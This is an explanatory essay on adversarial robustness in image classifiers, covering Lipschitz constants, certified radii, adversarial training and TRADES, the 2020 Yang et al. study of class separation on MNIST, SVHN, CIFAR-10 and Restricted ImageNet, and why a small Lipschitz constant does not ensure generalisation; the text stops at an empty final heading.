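# Lipschitz Control and Generalisation in Robust Classifiers

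## Adversarial perturbations, Lipschitz constants and generalisation gaps

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class, such as "cat" or "truck". The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple functions called layers. Engineers set the numbers inside those layers, called weights, by training the network on labelled pictures. A good classifier should be right on pictures it wasn't trained on, and should stay right when somebody changes one of those pictures slightly.

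One way to pursue the second aim is to make the scores change slowly as the picture changes. The Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which they can change, so a small constant guarantees this. A small constant alone does not secure both aims, because a function that returns the same scores for every picture has a constant of zero, the smallest possible, yet with ten equally common classes it is right only one time in ten. It is harder to say what a small constant does for a classifier that also fits its training data.

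### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, small by some chosen measure, that is designed to make a classifier err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered in this way. One network in the paper, trained on the 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits in MNIST, made no errors on its training images and misclassified only 1.54% of test images. An average adversarial distortion of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its training accuracy to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as large made the digits hard to read but still left about half the answers right. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, and ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this vulnerability.

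A robustness figure means little without the distance used to measure perturbations and the radius, which is the largest perturbation allowed. Two distances are in common use. The Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and the maximum-coordinate distance (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single value. A colour picture in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If an attacker may change each of them by 0.031, roughly 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the Euclidean length of the change can reach 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.72. Conversely, a guarantee against every perturbation of Euclidean length 1 covers changes of only about 0.018 per value if all the values change by the same amount.

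### Measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within a stated radius. Because these include the zero perturbation, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Researchers cannot test every perturbation, so they estimate robust accuracy from above and below. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The search can miss perturbations that exist, so accuracy under attack is an upper estimate. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a proof rules out any change of answer within the radius. It is a lower estimate because the classifier may withstand perturbations that no available proof covers.

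A generalisation gap is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on the test set. Suppose a classifier gets 100% of clean training pictures and 95% of clean test pictures right. When an attacker perturbs the pictures, those figures fall to 90% and 50%. Its clean gap is then 5 percentage points and its robust gap is 40. The gap measures how well accuracy carries over to new inputs, however high or low that accuracy is. For example, a classifier that gives every picture the same scores has almost no gap of either kind.

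### Lipschitz constants, global and local

Write F(x) for the list of scores that a classifier returns for the input x. Its global Lipschitz constant, under Euclidean distance, is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The bars stand for Euclidean length. The local Lipschitz constant at x is the smallest number that works for pairs inside a small ball around x. Both describe the scores. The answer itself jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, so no useful classifier has a finite constant for its answers.

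A function's global Lipschitz constant can be much larger than its local constant. Suppose a function of one variable is 0 for negative inputs, rises with slope 10 to reach 1 at x = 0.1, and stays at 1 after that. Its global constant is 10, but its local constant in a ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1 is 0. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, argued that an ideal robust classifier looks much like this, nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between classes, so that the global constant reflects only the transitions. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. However, the computation their method requires grows rapidly with each added layer, and they derived it for networks with a single hidden layer.

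There is also a standard argument that a small Lipschitz constant helps on unseen data. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) present it as a chain of upper bounds in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The generalisation gap is at most a multiple of the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels, and this complexity is at most a multiple of the largest Lipschitz constant in the family. However, the gap can be small while accuracy is poor on both training and unseen data. In the review's bound for networks with several outputs, the main term is the Lipschitz constant times the size of the largest input, and it has no factor that shrinks as the training set grows.

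### From one layer to a whole network

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. The outputs for two inputs x and x′ differ by W(x − x′), because b cancels. Any matrix rotates or reflects a vector, stretches it along perpendicular directions by factors called singular values, and then rotates or reflects it again. Rotations and reflections don't change lengths, so W can lengthen a difference by at most its largest singular value. This value, known as the spectral norm, is exactly the layer's Lipschitz constant. Convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, are also linear, so the same rule applies.

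Networks apply an activation function between linear layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has Lipschitz constant 1. If one layer multiplies a distance by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they multiply it by at most L₁ × L₂. The global Lipschitz constant of a network of linear layers with ReLU between them is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. Szegedy and colleagues used layer-by-layer bounds of this kind to examine why their networks were so unstable.

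The product of the layers' spectral norms can far exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two linear layers with a ReLU between them. The first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and the last layer multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3. Each layer has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But the network multiplies a positive input in either coordinate by 1.5 and maps a negative one to zero, so its true constant is 1.5. The bound is six times too large because the last layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches most, and the product of norms doesn't depend on which directions each layer stretches.

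Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured how loose the Lipschitz bound was for a small image network. After ordinary training, the bound was about 39.9 times the constant they estimated by searching for steep gradients. The search may have missed the steepest gradient, so the true factor could be smaller. When they trained the same architecture with a loss that accounts for the bound, the factor fell to 1.42. The looseness therefore depends partly on training, and training that accounts for the bound can make it nearly tight.

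### The certificate

If we know a classifier's Lipschitz constant, we can use its scores to prove that its prediction is stable. The proof uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The correct class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so we instead use M, the same difference computed for the predicted class.

Suppose that somebody adds a perturbation δ. The list of scores then moves by a Euclidean distance of at most L‖δ‖. The most damaging way to use up that movement is to lower the leading score and raise a rival's by the same amount a. Those two changes have a combined length of √(a² + a²) = √2 × a, so a is at most L‖δ‖/√2. The lead shrinks by 2a, which is at most √2 × L‖δ‖. This is true for every rival class, and so the prediction cannot change as long as

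‖δ‖ < M / (√2 × L).

A classifier with L = 3 whose two highest scores are 4 and 1 has a lead of 3 and a certified radius of 3/(√2 × 3), about 0.71. At that distance, the score vector can move by at most 3/√2, about 2.12. This is just enough for the two scores to tie at 2.5, because lowering 4 by 1.5 and raising 1 by 1.5 moves the vector by √(1.5² + 1.5²), also about 2.12.

A large margin does not by itself show that a classifier is robust. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by 100, so the certified radius stays the same. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a single CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on that image, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about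 0.24 on the same image.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this form of the formula for the global constant. Hein and Andriushchenko had already given what they describe as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs, using a local constant for the difference between two class scores. Their guarantee is exact for linear classifiers, but it applies only within the ball on which the local constant holds.

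Overestimating L by some factor shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. In the ordinary network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack used a perturbation of length 0.97, about eighty times as large. Training with the bound in the loss raised the median certified radius to 1.02, so half the test images were certified against perturbations larger than the median one that broke the ordinary network. If perturbations are measured by their largest change to any pixel, the same radius guarantees robustness only up to 0.036, and Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledged that a rival method did better by that measure.

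A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently mistakes a truck for a cat, the formula certifies "cat" over a wide radius. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only certified inputs that the classifier also labels correctly, so it depends on generalisation as well as on L.

Many designers fix L in advance. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network never changes by more than its input does, usually because every layer has a constant of at most 1, and the network's certified radius is M/√2. Several methods hold the layers to that limit, such as dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm. Training then only has to produce large margins for the correct classes.

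### Adversarial training and TRADES

The other main approach leaves the Lipschitz constant alone and trains on perturbed inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to generate adversarial examples, and training on them lowered the test error of an MNIST network. In its later form, adversarial training looks for weights that minimise the average, over the training set, of

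max loss(F(x′), y) over all x′ within distance ε of x,

where y is the correct label and the loss is a number that grows as the scores favour wrong classes.

The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so practitioners approximate it with a projected-gradient attack. The attack starts at or near x and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the allowed distance if necessary, and repeats. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, took ten steps of 0.007 within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 when training on CIFAR-10. They estimated that adversarial training usually takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

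Adversarial training maximises the loss only approximately, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and comes with no guarantee. Its measured robustness is also only as reliable as the attacks used to test it. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of 81.24% under one well-known attack, 56.61% under a projected-gradient attack of 20 steps and 56.43% under the same attack with 1,000 steps. Only the lowest figure is of much use as an estimate of the network's true robust accuracy, and it is still an upper bound.

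That network came from TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues proposed. They start from a simple identity. A classifier fails on a perturbed input either because it was wrong to begin with or because it was right but the input lies too near the decision boundary, so robust error is clean error plus "boundary error". TRADES gives each part its own term and minimises the average of

loss(F(x), y) + β × max D(F(x), F(x′)) over all x′ within distance ε of x.

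D measures how much the class probabilities at x′ differ from those at x. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the loss in that form, with β as the weight. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ.) The penalty is similar to a limit on the local Lipschitz constant around each training input, but it only discourages large differences during training and does not bound the constant. It also does not use the label y, so it is zero when the model makes the same wrong prediction with the same probabilities at x and x′, and only the first term of the loss favours correct predictions.

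The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On the easier MNIST digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

They also constructed a case in which the conflict is unavoidable. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into touching stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but perturbations of size ε can flip all its answers. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without perturbations, and no classifier has a lower robust error. If the stripes were more than 2ε apart, a classifier could place its boundaries in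 the gaps and reduce both clean and robust error to zero.

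## The 2020 study of separated image classes

In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, robustness and accuracy conflict where classes touch, but not once the classes are far enough apart. Whether they conflict for photographs therefore depends largely on how close pictures of different classes come to one another. *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured this in four image datasets and found the classes well separated compared with the perturbations that researchers usually allow. It concluded that the trade-off comes from the training methods and not from the data. The final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

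They had a practical reason to care whether robustness reduces accuracy. A self-driving car sees ordinary street signs nearly all the time and tampered ones rarely, so its designers may well do without robustness if it makes the car less accurate on ordinary signs.

### The claim of an inherent conflict

The claim they disputed came from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), in which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple dataset on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and consists of one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at a small value η when the label is +1 and at −η when it is −1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting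 the label, but with d weak features and η = 3/√d, the sign of their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η. This is too little to disguise the strong feature, but it is enough to move the centre of every weak feature from η to −η, or from −η to η. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on 1% of all inputs. The strong feature wrongly contradicts the weak ones on 5% of clean inputs, so the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of these. It therefore follows the weak features at least four times in five when the two disagree. Under attack, they disagree on the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, and following the weak features now gives the wrong answer. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those inputs right, so its robust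 accuracy cannot exceed 0.2 × 95% = 19%. Any clean errors elsewhere only lower this limit. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

The limit applies to every possible classifier, so more data or better training would not help. Tsipras and colleagues observed a similar loss of accuracy in experiments on real images, although they allowed that a classifier might still be both robust and accurate on a given benchmark.

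### Distances between pictures of different classes

Yang and colleagues computed the ℓ∞ distance from each training picture to the nearest training picture with a different label, then did the same for each test picture. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. The smallest distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, were as follows.

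| Dataset | Attack radius | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the attack radius. The decision boundary has to lie outside the attack radius of both pictures, so the relevant figure is half that distance, 0.106, which is still 3.4 times the radius. UCSD ML's blog post *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, a plain-language account of the work, also halves the distance. SVHN leaves much less room, as half the smallest distance between classes is 0.047, only one and a half times the radius.

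These figures leave out a few images. One image occurs twice in the SVHN training set, labelled once as a one and once as a five. Yang and colleagues left it out, along with a very close pair in which one label was plainly wrong. They also left out three Restricted ImageNet images that each occur twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. If they had kept the duplicates, the smallest distance in both datasets would have been zero.

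I don't think these exceptions weaken the argument much, since a classifier can still be correct and robust everywhere except around a handful of images.

A dataset's smallest distance can depend on just a few pictures. Adding more pictures can lower it but never raise it, so CIFAR-10's 0.212 is an upper bound on the smallest distance in the wider population of pictures from which the dataset comes.

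### A robust and accurate classifier for separated classes

If the classes are separated, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and Yang and colleagues proved this by constructing one. Write S₁, S₂ and so on for the classes, where Sᵢ contains every input that can occur with label i. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs, and dist(x, Sᵢ) the distance from x to the nearest member of Sᵢ. The classes are r-separated if any two inputs from different classes lie at least 2r apart. For each class, define

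fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Sᵢ) / r,

and let the classifier choose the class with the lowest value. (With a minus sign in front, these values are scores in the usual sense, where the highest wins.)

The proof first establishes that each fᵢ changes slowly. For any inputs x and x′ and any member s of Sᵢ, the triangle inequality gives d(x′, s) ≤ d(x′, x) + d(x, s). If s is the member nearest to x, it follows that dist(x′, Sᵢ) is at most d(x, x′) + dist(x, Sᵢ). The same holds with x and x′ exchanged, so

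|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) / r.

Each fᵢ therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.

An input x in class y is at distance zero from its own class, so f_y(x) = 0. It is at least 2r from any other class j, so f_j(x) ≥ 2. The classifier therefore labels x correctly, with a margin of at least 2.

Finally, if x′ is less than r away from x, each value changes by less than 1, so f_y(x′) is below 1 and f_j(x′) is above 1 for every other class. The correct class still has the lowest value, so the classifier is right on every input and under every perturbation smaller than r. At a distance of exactly r, the two values can tie, for instance halfway between two inputs of different classes that are 2r apart. Yang and colleagues include this distance in their theorem, which makes it slightly too strong, but the difference doesn't matter when the attack radius is well below r.

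For CIFAR-10, with r = 0.106, an attack of size 0.031 changes each value by at most 0.29. The correct class then has a value of at most 0.29, and every other class has a value of at least 1.71.

The first step of the proof holds for all pairs of inputs, so the functions fᵢ have a global Lipschitz constant of 1/r. Yang and colleagues stated their theorem for local constants because globally Lipschitz networks at the time seemed either unable to fit the data or too hard to optimise. The construction implies that, for separated classes, limiting the global constant does not by itself rule out a perfect fit.

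The classifier needs the distance to every input that could occur in a class, but a training set is only a sparse sample of those inputs. Yang and colleagues also gave the pictures random labels and computed the distances again. The smallest distance between differently labelled training pictures in CIFAR-10 fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and half of 0.125 is still twice the attack radius. The same construction therefore produces a classifier that assigns every training picture its random label and withstands every attack of radius 0.031, but it could only guess the random label of a new picture.

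Yang and colleagues took the fall in the smallest distances as a sign that pictures of the same class lie closer together. The CIFAR-10 averages hardly support this. The mean distance from a training picture to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. Its classes seem to be separate mainly because almost all the pictures in CIFAR-10 are far apart.

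Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks can represent such a classifier at all, by training some networks on the test pictures as well as the training pictures. The CIFAR-10 network then classified every test picture correctly and kept 99.99% accuracy under attack. Its architecture can evidently fit a function that is accurate and resists the attack on those pictures, but the result is not evidence about new ones. A later section covers whether training can find such a function from a realistic number of examples.

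### How much of the dispute remains

The example of Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated for any positive r. Its weak features follow bell curves, which have no end, so any combination of them can occur with either label, as can either value of the strong feature. The smallest distance between the classes is therefore zero. Yang and colleagues added that the limit on robust accuracy applies only when the attacker can move each weak feature by the full distance between its two centres. They argued that typical attacks on images are much smaller than r. This is accurate for three of their datasets but overstated for SVHN, where the attack radius is about two-thirds of r.

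This reply works only if real classes are separated. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) argues that they overlap, and includes a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. Even the best possible classifier gets some of these ambiguous pictures wrong, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. Requiring the same answer throughout a ball around each input makes the classes overlap more and raises this error. From estimates of the overlap, Zhang and Sun calculated that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. The best certified result they cited was 62.84%.

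That ceiling looks too low compared with the accuracy that models keep under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model kept 75.28% accuracy under a standard set of four attacks with a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. That figure is an upper estimate, however. Overlap between classes surely puts some limit on robust accuracy, and the theorem of Yang and colleagues does not apply where classes overlap.

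Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied this harder case for two classes. They assumed that inputs can occur everywhere, with no gap between the classes, and that the classifier may take any shape. They bounded the distance between the regions that the most accurate classifier and the most robust classifier for an attack radius ε assign to the same class. This distance is at most a constant times √ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth.

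An earlier bound, by Morris and Murray, was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.031, this factor is about 0.999, so the bound barely shrinks with ε. The new exponents don't depend on d, although the constants do. However, the result is about geometry, and a small shift of the boundary has little effect on accuracy only if few inputs lie near it.

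Whatever its cause, the trade-off persists in practice. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison had a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best standard model. Bunzel could match 184 of the robust models with a standard model of the same or a similar architecture, and only two of those 184 had a higher clean accuracy than their counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists the original claim among the explanations of the trade-off.

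### Smoothness and accuracy after training

Yang and colleagues suspected that existing methods fail to find the robust and accurate classifier either because the networks are not smooth enough around the data or because they do not generalise. To examine both possibilities, they trained networks with several methods and compared the results.

Natural training simply minimises the loss on unmodified pictures. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, which is large when small changes to the pixels would change the loss quickly. Locally linear regularisation penalises the loss for departing from a straight-line approximation around each picture. The comparison also included adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training, which minimises a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses. (Robust self-training normally uses unlabelled pictures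 too, but Yang and colleagues left those out to keep the comparison fair.)

They estimated smoothness with a search similar to a projected-gradient attack. For each test picture x, the search takes ten steps within the attack radius and looks for the x′ with the largest ratio

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞.

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all the outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. The measured constant is the average of these ratios over the test set. It is not strictly a Lipschitz constant, because it averages over images and the search may miss the steepest direction. It also depends on the scale of the outputs.

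For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained a 40-layer wide residual network once with each method. They measured robust accuracy with a ten-step attack of radius 0.031. The accuracies below are percentages of the test set, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Measured constant | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
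| Gradient regularisation | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 | 14.16 | 3.94 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 | 14.80 | 44.60 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 22.42 | 14.23 | 47.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 | 14.47 | 42.65 |

Natural training produced by far the steepest network, and the attack succeeded against it on every test picture. The network's robust gap is zero only because the attack also succeeded on every training picture.

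Gradient regularisation and adversarial training had similar constants, 28.5 and 26.2, but their robust test accuracies were 21.3% and 43.5%. Their robust accuracies on training pictures, calculated by adding the robust gap to the robust test accuracy, were about 25% and 93%. Gradient regularisation thus left the network vulnerable even on its training pictures, while adversarial training made it robust on them, but its robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on new pictures.

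The margin, which the measured constant does not account for, is a likely reason for the difference on the training pictures. The network with gradient regularisation also fitted its clean training pictures less well, with 94.90% accuracy against 99.84% for adversarial training. The UCSD ML blog post suggests that this network was underfitting.

Yang and colleagues wrote that natural training and both kinds of regularisation generalise much better than the more robust methods. For gradient regularisation on CIFAR-10, this is true only of the robust gap, which is small because robust training accuracy was low. Its clean gap of 14.16 points is about the same as that of TRADES.

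The TRADES runs give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the weight β. Raising β from 1 to 6 cut the measured Lipschitz constant by more than half and raised robust accuracy by about 5 points. The gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones fell by only 2 points, to just under 43.

The size of these gaps depends partly on how the networks were trained. Yang and colleagues did not aim for the best performance and used no weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The earlier TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues reached about 56% robust accuracy at the same radius, under a longer attack. Robust overfitting, discussed in a later section, may also have widened the gaps.

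The results on MNIST were much better. With the larger of two networks, TRADES at β = 6 reached 99.59% clean and 98.73% robust accuracy, with a robust gap of less than one point. Natural training of the same network reached 99.51% clean accuracy, so TRADES did not reduce clean accuracy. With the smaller network, the same setting produced the lowest Lipschitz constant of any method but only 97.54% clean and 93.68% robust accuracy, compared with 99.31% and 97.21% for adversarial training. Under TRADES, the smaller network classified only 97.50% of its training images correctly, which suggests that it could not both fit the data and be that smooth.

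Yang and colleagues contrasted their results with those for linear classifiers, where limiting the Lipschitz constant widens the input margin and helps generalisation. In their neural networks, the methods that produced smoother functions mostly had larger generalisation gaps, and they concluded that imposing smoothness in these ways appears to hurt generalisation. The comparison can't establish that smoothness was the cause, because the methods differ in many other ways.

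### Dropout

Since generalisation seemed to be the weak point, Yang and colleagues tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one output. The share was 0.5 for SVHN and 0.2 for CIFAR-10.

On SVHN it helped every robust method they tried. With TRADES at β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, while the robust gap fell from 33.33 to 7.91 points and the measured constant halved. The best robust accuracy was 63.24%, with β = 6. (The text of the paper gives 62.41% as the best, which does not match its own table.)

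The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, without → with dropout | Robust gap | Measured constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 43.51 → 43.07 | 49.94 → 44.05 | 26.23 → 31.59 |
| Robust self-training | 41.75 → 40.24 | 43.54 → 33.07 | 23.80 → 34.45 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 46.63 → 49.01 | 47.67 → 35.03 | 22.42 → 14.69 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 48.58 → 52.32 | 42.65 → 26.49 | 13.05 → 8.13 |

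Dropout made the TRADES networks smoother and more robust. It raised the measured Lipschitz constant for adversarial training and robust self-training, and slightly lowered their robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues first wrote that dropout improved smoothness on CIFAR-10 only for TRADES, which is correct for the robust methods, but a paragraph later they wrote that it lowers the constant for all methods. Adversarial training and robust self-training are exceptions to that claim, as is natural training on SVHN, where the constant rose from 149.82 to 152.38.

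A narrower gap did not always come with better robust test accuracy. For robust self-training on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by more than 10 points because robust accuracy fell by about 12 points on the training set and by less on the test set. For TRADES at β = 6, a gain of 3.7 points on the test set accounts for less than a quarter of the narrowing, and the rest comes from a loss on the training set. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes for adversarial training may be due to chance.

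### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS reviewers of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) objected to both the theory and the experiments. One reviewer thought that well-separated classes do not exist outside curated datasets, because real pictures vary in lighting and lens quality and objects partly hide one another. The authors replied that r-separation requires only that pictures of different classes stay a minimum distance apart, not that pictures of the same class form a tight cluster, and that dimmer light does not change the class of the object in a picture. This answers the point about lighting, but not the cases where a picture could reasonably carry either label. The paper itself warned that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

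The same reviewer objected that the classifier in the proof would need all the training data whenever it classifies a picture. It would in fact need more, since the proof uses the complete classes. The authors answered that they never meant anyone to use this classifier and had constructed it to prove that separated data do not force a trade-off.

Another reviewer considered the ten-step attack too weak to measure robustness. The authors cited their results from a stronger attack, which targets each possible wrong class in turn and takes 20 steps for each. It lowered the robust accuracy of most networks by 1 to 5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training fell from 43.51% to 42.11% and TRADES at β = 6 from 48.58% to 46.05%, so TRADES remained ahead. Locally linear regularisation fell further, from 22.05% to 14.58%. The reviewer accepted this evidence but still found the discussion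 of generalisation weak, and wanted a comparison with early stopping (ending training before overfitting sets in). Both attacks are limited by later standards, and the models in Bunzel's comparison had to withstand a combination of four attacks.

A third reviewer pointed to networks that did not fit the supposed link between smoothness and robustness. On Restricted ImageNet, for example, TRADES at β = 1 had a measured Lipschitz constant of 2,145 and a robust accuracy of 79.90%, while gradient regularisation gave a smoother network, with a constant of 887, but a robust accuracy of only 62.14%. The reviewer also wrote that "Dropout is not a solution" and regretted that the paper offered no method for achieving both aims. The authors agreed that they had no such method, but said they had contributed evidence that one should exist. The reviewer remained unconvinced. In the summary published by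 NeurIPS, the area chair judged the contributions novel and solid, and hoped that the criticism would lead to other ways of making classifiers smooth.

Yang and colleagues expected progress to come from changing several parts of training at once, including network architectures, loss functions and optimisation methods. They believed future methods would achieve robustness by imposing both Lipschitzness and effective generalisation.

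## Why a small Lipschitz constant does not ensure generalisation

Yang and colleagues treated smoothness and generalisation as separate aims because, in their experiments, achieving one did not ensure the other. Other researchers assume a closer link. Luo and colleagues, for instance, describe Lipschitz continuity as a property that governs both robustness and generalisation. The Lipschitz constant alone cannot govern both, however well a network is trained. Combining a small constant with large margins is more promising and provides generalisation guarantees, although these are weak for neural networks.

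### Rescaling the scores

Rescaling a classifier's scores changes the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. The scores also keep their order, so no prediction changes. Dividing all the scores by 100 therefore makes the Lipschitz constant 100 times smaller without changing clean accuracy, robust accuracy or either generalisation gap.

This is why von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, consider the Lipschitz constant of the scores uninformative on its own. It need not reflect the shape of the decision boundary. The exception is a constant of exactly zero, which means the classifier is right only by chance.

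The rescaling can also be split across the layers. In a four-layer ReLU network without bias terms, dividing the weights of every layer by about 3.16 divides the scores by about 100 (3.16⁴). Two networks can therefore make identical predictions even though their spectral norms differ in every layer. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this problem because its designers fix the scale in advance, but it can still fit meaningless labels.

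### Arbitrary labels

Four training points lie on a line at 0, 2, 4 and 6. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so r = 1, and in the distance construction of Yang and colleagues the value for each class is the distance to the nearest training point of that class. The classifier predicts the class with the lowest value. The table shows the values for two labellings that differ only at the point 4.

| Point | First labelling | Distance to cat, truck | Second labelling | Distance to cat, truck |
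|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat | 0, 2 | cat | 0, 2 |
| 2 | truck | 2, 0 | truck | 2, 0 |
| 4 | truck | 2, 0 | cat | 0, 2 |
| 6 | cat | 0, 2 | cat | 0, 4 |

By the earlier proof, both classifiers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and no perturbation shorter than 1 changes the label either one gives to a training point. But the first labels a new input at 4.5 "truck", and the second labels it "cat". The classifiers have the same Lipschitz constant and are equally robust on the training points, so neither property helps us choose between them.

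There are 16 ways to label four points with two classes. The construction fits the 14 that use both classes, and a constant classifier fits the other two. If we toss a coin for every label, including those of new points, the classifier still has 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training points, but on average it gets only half the new points right. Any upper bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the Lipschitz constant and the positions of the training points must therefore be at least 50 percentage points.

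The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Labels of +1 and −1 differ by at most 2, so if the training points lie at least 2r apart, the slope between any two of them is at most 2/(2r) = 1/r. McShane's extension theorem then gives a function on the whole space that fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. Real images are far enough apart for this, as Yang and colleagues found when they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels.

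Crowding limits this construction. A line from 0 to 6 has room for only four points that are at least 2 apart. Among any five points on it, some pair must be within 1.5 of each other, so fitting every labelling takes a constant of at least 2/1.5, or about 1.33. With thousands of points on the line, a limit on the constant would rule out most random labellings. But in high dimensions, many more points fit without crowding. A cube with sides of length 2 in 20 dimensions has 2²⁰ corners, or about a million, and no two of them are closer than 2. A function with constant 1 can fit random labels on all of them.

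### Counting smooth functions

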